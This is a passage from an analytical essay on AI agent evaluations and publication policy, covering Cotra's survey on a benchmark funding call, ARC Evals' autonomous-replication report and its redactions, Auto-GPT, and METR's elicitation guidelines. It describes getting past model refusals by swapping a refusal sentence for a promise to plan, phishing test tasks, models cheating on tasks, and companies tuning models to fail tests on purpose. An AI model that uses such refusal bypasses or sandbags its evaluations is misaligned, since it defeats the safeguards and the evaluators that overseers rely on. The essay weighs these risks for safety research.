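Open Philanthropy's reasoning for the first call was close to Christiano's. Experts disagreed sharply about whether agents would soon rival human professionals, and existing tests could not settle the question. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks so realistic and demanding that a high score would worry sceptics and a low score would reassure people who feared imminent catastrophe. One example it gave of a task with serious consequences was making a million dollars. It acknowledged that such benchmarks might accelerate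 dangerous AI, but concluded that the benefits outweighed this risk.

Cotra wanted to know whether other experienced people would stop her if they could. She was worried about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many people can take an action that affects everybody. Suppose 20 funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking it good. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The most optimistic funder decides for everyone, so a funder who feels optimistic should first check what the others think.

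In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) reports that she emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. ("RFPs" are requests for proposals.) She tried to include academics, staff of AI companies, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. She told them plainly that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, and linked to a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects. Thirty people (64%) replied.

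The survey had five substantive questions. The first asked for an instinctive reaction, before careful thought or deference to others. Sixteen respondents felt positive and 14 did not, including 11 who felt torn or found it complicated. The second asked how independent their view was on a scale from 1 to 5, and 25 people chose 4 or 5. The main question asked for their considered view on whether running the call would be positive or negative, ignoring anything better Cotra might do with her time. Respondents could explain their answers in their own words in the other two.

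| Considered view | Respondents | Share of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11 | 37% |
| Lean positive | 14 | 47% |
| No idea | 4 | 13% |
| Lean negative | 1 | 3% |
| Negative | 0 | 0% |

The answers address Cotra's immediate worry quite well. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 she asked (53%) would still have been in favour. A funder worried about acting alone could reasonably go ahead on that basis.

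The survey is much weaker evidence about whether the research would reduce risk. It had no question about how large the benefits and costs were. Support may also have been less firm than the wording suggests, because "positive" meant only that respondents were about as confident as they ever were on disputed questions of AI strategy. Someone whose confidence on such questions never goes much above 55% could choose "positive" at 55%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave the most favourable answer but wrote that he was not confident the project was net-positive. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

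Agreement among 25 people would be stronger evidence if they had formed their views independently. Many of them had presumably read the same arguments, so a mistaken premise in those arguments could have led them to the same mistake. Christiano was one of the 17 respondents who let Cotra publish their names. He was also married to her, so ARC Evals, part of the organisation he ran, could not apply for the money. Cotra disclosed the marriage, and one vote makes little difference to the totals.

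One critic argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people herself, opened her email with the words "I want to launch", and did not make the survey anonymous. Someone hoping for a grant might have hesitated to object. No one can know how many did, though 14 of the 30 still reported that their instinct was not positive.

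The survey also concerned a particular funding call, which limits its relevance to ARC Evals. Someone could support paying academics to write new tests and still want an evaluator to keep the design of its best agent secret. Cotra's call excluded projects whose main purpose was to design better agents, although a project could incidentally improve existing designs while testing a benchmark. Her limit was stricter than that of Christiano's reader, which allowed people to share scaffolding.

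### Two objections from the survey

Oliver Habryka leaned positive on the call but felt torn. His answer depended on how much it would pay for research on making frontier models more agentic. He thought a $5 million project to train a model on many kinds of games would be bad, but that fine-tuning projects costing less than about $1 million were probably good. This fits his expectation that end-to-end training would produce the most capable agents. He was also more confident that slowing AI down was good than Cotra's argument required, and he was not convinced that present-day humanity was better placed to handle the arrival of superhuman AI.

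The final call mostly met his condition. It funded tests instead of new agents, and it offered $0.3 million to $3 million per project, so no ordinary grant would have covered the training run he described. His objection still applies indirectly if a company uses the benchmark to guide a much larger training run of its own.

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, answered "no idea". He agreed that seeing what models can do was more or less necessary, but thought evaluations had a good chance of missing the real problems and creating a false sense of security. Even accurate evaluations might achieve nothing, because he knew of no workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities. He expected people either to continue straight into disaster or to realise they were in serious danger, slow down a great deal and find another approach. He wanted people to start work immediately on hard limits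 for the existing kind of AI and on alternatives to it. Evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he did not expect anyone to use them that way.

This is a serious problem for Christiano's estimate, since understanding reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. If governments and companies would fully use the information in one case out of five and ignore it otherwise, the expected benefit falls to a fifth, and a ratio between 5 and 10 drops to between 1 and 2.

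Later events give Soares some support. OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training in the summer of 2026 after agents attacked outside systems, while no published benchmark score had led to a comparable response. Some people who follow AI policy conclude that test results don't persuade lawmakers unless they come with specific recommendations and a means of enforcing them. Others reply that the results are also for experts, who need to know how far AI has progressed whether or not politicians listen. One example is OpenAI's test for models that exceed their instructions.

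Open Philanthropy closed the call on agents in July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. It opened another in February 2025, partly because AI systems had already reached or nearly reached the top scores on some of the relevant tests. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR were warning in the title of their latest results that the abilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

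## What ARC Evals withheld in 2023 and what METR publishes now

ARC Evals had released its first public report by 1 August 2023, the day after Christiano posted his case for sharing more. The report left out much of what he thought ARC Evals should eventually share. The decision to withhold this material is a useful test of the arguments, because ARC Evals explained its reasons and later published most of what it had left out.

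### Twelve tasks and four agents

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues examined how close agents were to surviving without human help, an ability they called "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A system has ARA to the extent that it can make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. It doesn't have to be able to steal its own weights, because the team wanted the threshold to be useful even if someone else leaked or stole them.

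The team built four agents, three based on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The simplest had GPT-4 write out its reasoning and run commands on a server. The others could also delegate subtasks to new copies of the model or to a web-browsing agent, and one of them used a pre-release version of GPT-4. Each agent attempted 12 tasks under human supervision, ranging from finding a password in a file system to phishing for a volunteer student's university login.

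The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, GPT-4 researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student, made an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Claude had to make its own scaffolding program restart after any crash, but it issued a command that would have shut the program down if the command and the program had been running on the same machine.

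Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA, and that casual users of the same models were highly unlikely to get close without fine-tuning. They were less confident about the near future. They thought scaffolding could plausibly improve fast because few people had seriously researched it, which is close to Christiano's premise for an overhang. Fine-tuning also seemed to help, since the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the earlier version.

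### What the first report left out

ARC Evals withheld complete transcripts of the agents' runs, its more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly, and the agents' code. It also hid the exact syntax of the scaffolding in the excerpts it published.

The report still explained how the loop worked, linked to full instructions for every task, and included small fixes to the prompts, such as telling GPT-4 to print a variable if it needed to see the value. It also described how staff got past the models' refusals to do unethical things. They replaced a sentence like "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, and the model usually carried on. This technique was arguably more useful for misuse than many of the withheld transcripts would have been, so ARC Evals seems to have made the redactions mainly to slow the spread of better agents.

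ARC Evals staff's best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk and done relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities. On average they were sympathetic to Christiano's arguments but less confident than he was, and they disagreed among themselves. They also guessed that most of the relevant people would have approved. But some draft reviewers had significant concerns, there had been little public discussion, and ARC Evals thought its own analysis was at an early stage, so it decided to err on the side of caution "for the time being".

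So ARC Evals withheld transcripts because some reviewers objected, even though its best guess favoured release and a majority probably supported it. Ajeya Cotra, who helped draft the report, used a looser rule a few weeks later, when she decided that broad support among the people she surveyed was enough to go ahead with a funding call. The stricter rule is easier to defend for transcripts, because a group can release them later but cannot take them back. ARC Evals left open the option of publishing more once the risk was clearly minimal or further analysis gave it enough confidence.

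In the meantime, safety researchers could ask for access, and ARC Evals planned to share some of the material with AI laboratories and policymakers. This arrangement kept the material from hobbyists more effectively than from the companies best placed to build stronger agents, though those companies probably had the least to learn from it.

The redactions also made the results harder to interpret. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, one reader was surprised that GPT-4 had failed to count the dogs in an image. The reader tried the task in ChatGPT with no scaffolding, passed back only error messages, and got reasonable counts. The reader also had a publicly available browsing agent look for recent recruits at a former employer, and it found two email addresses in about 20 minutes. Those two recruits had joined within the past seven months, while the task specified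 six.

A member of the team replied that the report did not claim GPT-4 could not count dogs. Each agent had made only one attempt, and the team had seen some agents solve the task or come close. Agents working alone often got near the end and then failed on a very small problem. The reader answered that the important question was whether any agent could ever do it, given a reasonable number of tries and some assistance. Full transcripts would have helped both of them by letting anyone check whether the model or a minor flaw in the agent caused a failure.

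### Auto-GPT and the system card

The strongest evidence that evaluators can hasten the development of agents comes from ARC Evals itself. It had tested an early GPT-4 for OpenAI, which described the tests in the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's limitations and risks. Toran Bruce Richards, who developed the popular program Auto-GPT, later told ARC Evals in writing that this description had inspired him. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and Auto-GPT followed on 30 March.

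ARC Evals thought that something similar would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because LangChain was developed independently before ARC Evals published its work. This is reasonable, but LangChain is a toolkit, so it is better evidence that the parts were available than of when somebody would have assembled them into an agent that caught public attention. BabyAGI appeared only three days after Auto-GPT, which is better evidence about timing unless its developer had been reading the same system card.

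One such case proves that the danger is real, but not how much time the system card saved. Suppose a rival would have launched an equally popular agent two weeks later, and that each day of speed-up removes half a day of useful preparation. About a week of preparation would then be lost, but only if the whole field advanced by the same two weeks. That seems unlikely, since Auto-GPT did worse in METR's later tests than a basic loop around the same model. Auto-GPT's main effect was probably to attract attention, which matters most to critics who expect attention to bring in money and talent.

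Auto-GPT is also an unusual example that probably overstates the typical harm, because most published descriptions of a test do not lead to the most popular project on GitHub. But ARC Evals knows about this case only because Richards told it, and other programmers may have used the same description without saying so.

The August redactions would not have prevented it either. Richards had seen a general description of a test and did not need the transcripts or code that ARC Evals later withheld. An old version of METR's home page explains the whole method in a few sentences. Nobody could keep that method secret and still tell the public how GPT-4 was tested before its release.

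The redactions did not stop outsiders from imitating the report either. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a programmer's similar GPT-4 agent, which could run commands and control a Chrome browser. It completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, and it also created a Bitcoin wallet. The programmer spent only two or three hours improving the prompt. The comparison is loose, because the agent ran on a laptop with fewer accounts and credentials, but it suggests that outsiders did not need the missing details to build an equally good agent.

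The programmer then faced the same decision as ARC Evals and hesitated to release the code. One reader recommended publishing the test without the agent, and another warned about the unilateralist's curse. The programmer had suggested that release might be harmless because anyone could easily write the same code. A third reader replied that the code being easy to write reduces both the benefits and the harms of release, without showing which is larger. The agent eventually became public as part of METR's task workbench, a set of materials for people who test models.

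### Scores without names

One of Christiano's readers proposed publishing only the best result on each task, so that laboratories would not compete over ARC Evals' tests. A member of the team pointed out that the report already gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models.

Reporting only the best result shows whether at least one agent succeeded. Reporting a count also shows how many succeeded, which is useful for judging risk but can reveal more about individual agents. If all four agents complete a task, readers know that Claude did, but if only two do, they could be two GPT-4 agents or one GPT-4 agent and Claude. The report also disclosed that the released GPT-4 had beaten the earlier version, but both belonged to OpenAI, so no rival could use the comparison in its advertising.

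METR now publishes time horizons for named models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over the results, as the reader feared. Anonymous scores would be of little use in METR's current reports, which assess whether a specific company's models are dangerous and what that company may build next.

### A committee that could only advise and criticise

Before it was renamed METR, ARC Evals also set up a body to oversee its own riskiest decisions. In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, it warned that its experiments could go wrong without proper supervision, and that full details of its methods could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop.

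ARC Evals kept the main responsibility for both. The committee was to advise on the decisions with the highest potential for catastrophic damage. It could criticise ARC Evals in public but had no legal power over it. The threat of public criticism can sway a group whose influence depends on its reputation, but only if committee members hear about a decision in time and are willing to speak up. A decision that would speed up agents by a week or two would also be an odd one to bring to a committee on catastrophes, even if many such weeks add up.

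ARC Evals said it should impose risks on society only when they were small compared with those that AI developers imposed, and when the benefits were commensurate. The comparison makes some sense, since there is little point in forbidding an evaluator to do what companies do on a far larger scale. But if developers build more dangerous systems, evaluators can take larger risks and still meet the first condition.

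### From redaction to release

ARC Evals became independent of the Alignment Research Center in September 2023 and took the name METR that December. That month, METR also offered a bounty for new, difficult tasks, so outsiders began to help write the tests. A fuller version of *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) appeared in December too and was revised in January 2024. It described the August report as "more redacted", linked to full transcripts, and added the prompts and a table of how each agent had failed, but it still left out the agents' code.

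This fits the plan ARC Evals announced in August. By December, the models behind the agents in the transcripts were at least nine months old and many people had built agents of their own, so developers probably had less to learn from the material. Because of the delay, outsiders could not check the failures for about four months.

METR went further in March 2024 by publishing guidelines for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. It included baseline agents that other testers could use, though it expected laboratories to have significantly better ones. METR gave three reasons for putting effort into elicitation: somebody may steal the model and fine-tune it, users may try many clever prompts, and a company could adjust a model so that it fails particular tests while keeping most of the dangerous ability.

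Testers improve the agent on one set of tasks, then run it on another. They sort the remaining failures by how easy they are to fix. A failure is "spurious" if a small change would fix it on nearly any task, as when an agent waits for a user's approval in a test that has no user. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Some fixes help on one kind of task but hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens. Testers must correct spurious failures or count them as successes, but real ones still count as failures.

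For example, suppose an agent passes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 15 for spurious reasons and fails 45 for real ones. The testers can report a score of 55. This estimates what a better agent could do without building one, so the testers have no improved scaffold to keep secret. This method is probably the most useful part of the guidelines for anyone worried about an agent overhang. However, it depends on judging correctly which failures are easy to fix. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

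The guidelines also contain long lists of common failures, such as giving up with most of the token budget left or reading web pages with a command-line tool when a browser is available. Seven months earlier, ARC Evals had withheld its detailed account of its agents' weaknesses. The lists are more general than that account, but a developer could still use them to decide what to fix first.

| Material | August 2023 | Later |
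|---|---|---|
| Results | Number of agents that completed each task | Each agent's failures (December 2023), then scores for named models |
| Transcripts | Two runs in summary, with excerpts | Full transcripts (December 2023) |
| Prompts | A few examples | Added to the report (December 2023) |
| Agents' code | Withheld | Baseline agents for other testers (March 2024) |
| Typical weaknesses | Brief account | Long general lists (March 2024) |

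The group also described its purpose differently in 2023, when it said that it developed methods to give early warning of dangerous models. METR now describes its mission as to "discover and publish evidence" about what AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well safeguards work. Beth Barnes gave a reason for this emphasis in *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview recorded in February 2025. She said that "the experts are not on top of this" and that she wanted to dispel the belief that they would warn everyone when it was time to worry.

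Publishing results has continued to help some of the people critics worry about. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's work when they called the performance of long-running agents the exponential curve to bet on. *Measuring is not enough anymore* infers that the time-horizon chart has probably brought more venture funding into AI. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in Auto-GPT's case, where Richards said that ARC Evals' work had inspired him. Grady and Huang showed only that they found METR's results persuasive.

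### When the developer decides

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, includes some details that ARC Evals would probably have considered too sensitive to publish in August 2023. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Counting the model's cheating as success would raise the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks would raise it to 3 hours 28 minutes. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do significantly worse than METR's usual agent, with a time horizon below an hour, although the two did not run on exactly the same tasks.

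But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The assessment also relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, such as that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not verified them.

Such an arrangement could improve elicitation without spreading the methods, since a developer can show an evaluator its best techniques in private. It also lets the developer decide what stays secret. ARC Evals could release its own transcripts when it thought the risk had passed, but METR cannot release OpenAI's confidential information. When Anthropic removed more than half of METR's most informative evidence from the October 2026 assessment, outsiders could not repeat the work the way the programmer with the laptop had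 in 2023.

### Missing capabilities or improving them in public

In the 2025 LessWrong dispute about whether AI models had large untapped abilities, the critic who wrote the original post applied the dilemma about elicitation to METR and AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended computer tasks, arguing that such groups either miss abilities or improve agents in public. The critic thought both groups were bad on their own terms and should have been calling for a pause in AI development instead.

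The reader who counted dogs in 2023 had already made the first half of this charge, and Auto-GPT supports the second, but the two halves need not be equally serious. One participant replied that scaffolding made little difference on the kind of software tasks METR used. On a set of real software bugs, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with only a command line and 74% in a fuller setup. METR's own scaffolding work had also gained less than waiting six months for better post-training would have. On that evidence, METR had neither missed much nor given much away.

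The critic remained unconvinced, arguing that the commercial coding tools Cursor and Claude Code presumably existed because they helped. METR didn't build such products, so its failure to find large gains might only show that it was bad at looking for them. This was a fair objection in 2025. METR later compared Claude Code with a plain loop and found that it did no better, which largely answers the objection for software tasks with a clear result. The comparison doesn't settle the question for messier work like AI Village's, on which companies have spent far less effort.

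The participant who defended METR was more worried about post-training. The first half of the charge is stronger there, because an outside evaluator usually cannot retrain a company's best model and so could miss abilities that further training would bring out. For the same reason, it has few training methods to give away.

The second half also has a version that does not depend on scaffolding. In a separate discussion of difficult benchmarks, one commenter argued that the benchmarks themselves would advance AI more than any scaffold their makers could build. The commenter's reasoning was that OpenAI had learned from good results that its research was heading in the right direction, and that others might follow after seeing them. If so, METR could speed up progress by publishing a score even if it used the simplest possible agent. How much this matters depends on whether the large companies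 already have equally good tests of their own.

Another reader in the 2025 dispute described a way to avoid both halves of the charge. If a strange prompt got an old model to give instructions for a new biological weapon, policymakers should learn that this is possible, but the prompt should stay secret. ARC Evals did roughly this in 2023, when it published its results but withheld the working details of its agents. The method requires the public to trust the evaluator, and readers who doubted the result about the dogs had little to go on until the transcripts came out four months later. Private access for independent researchers, which ARC Evals also offered, would let them check a finding without making the prompt public.
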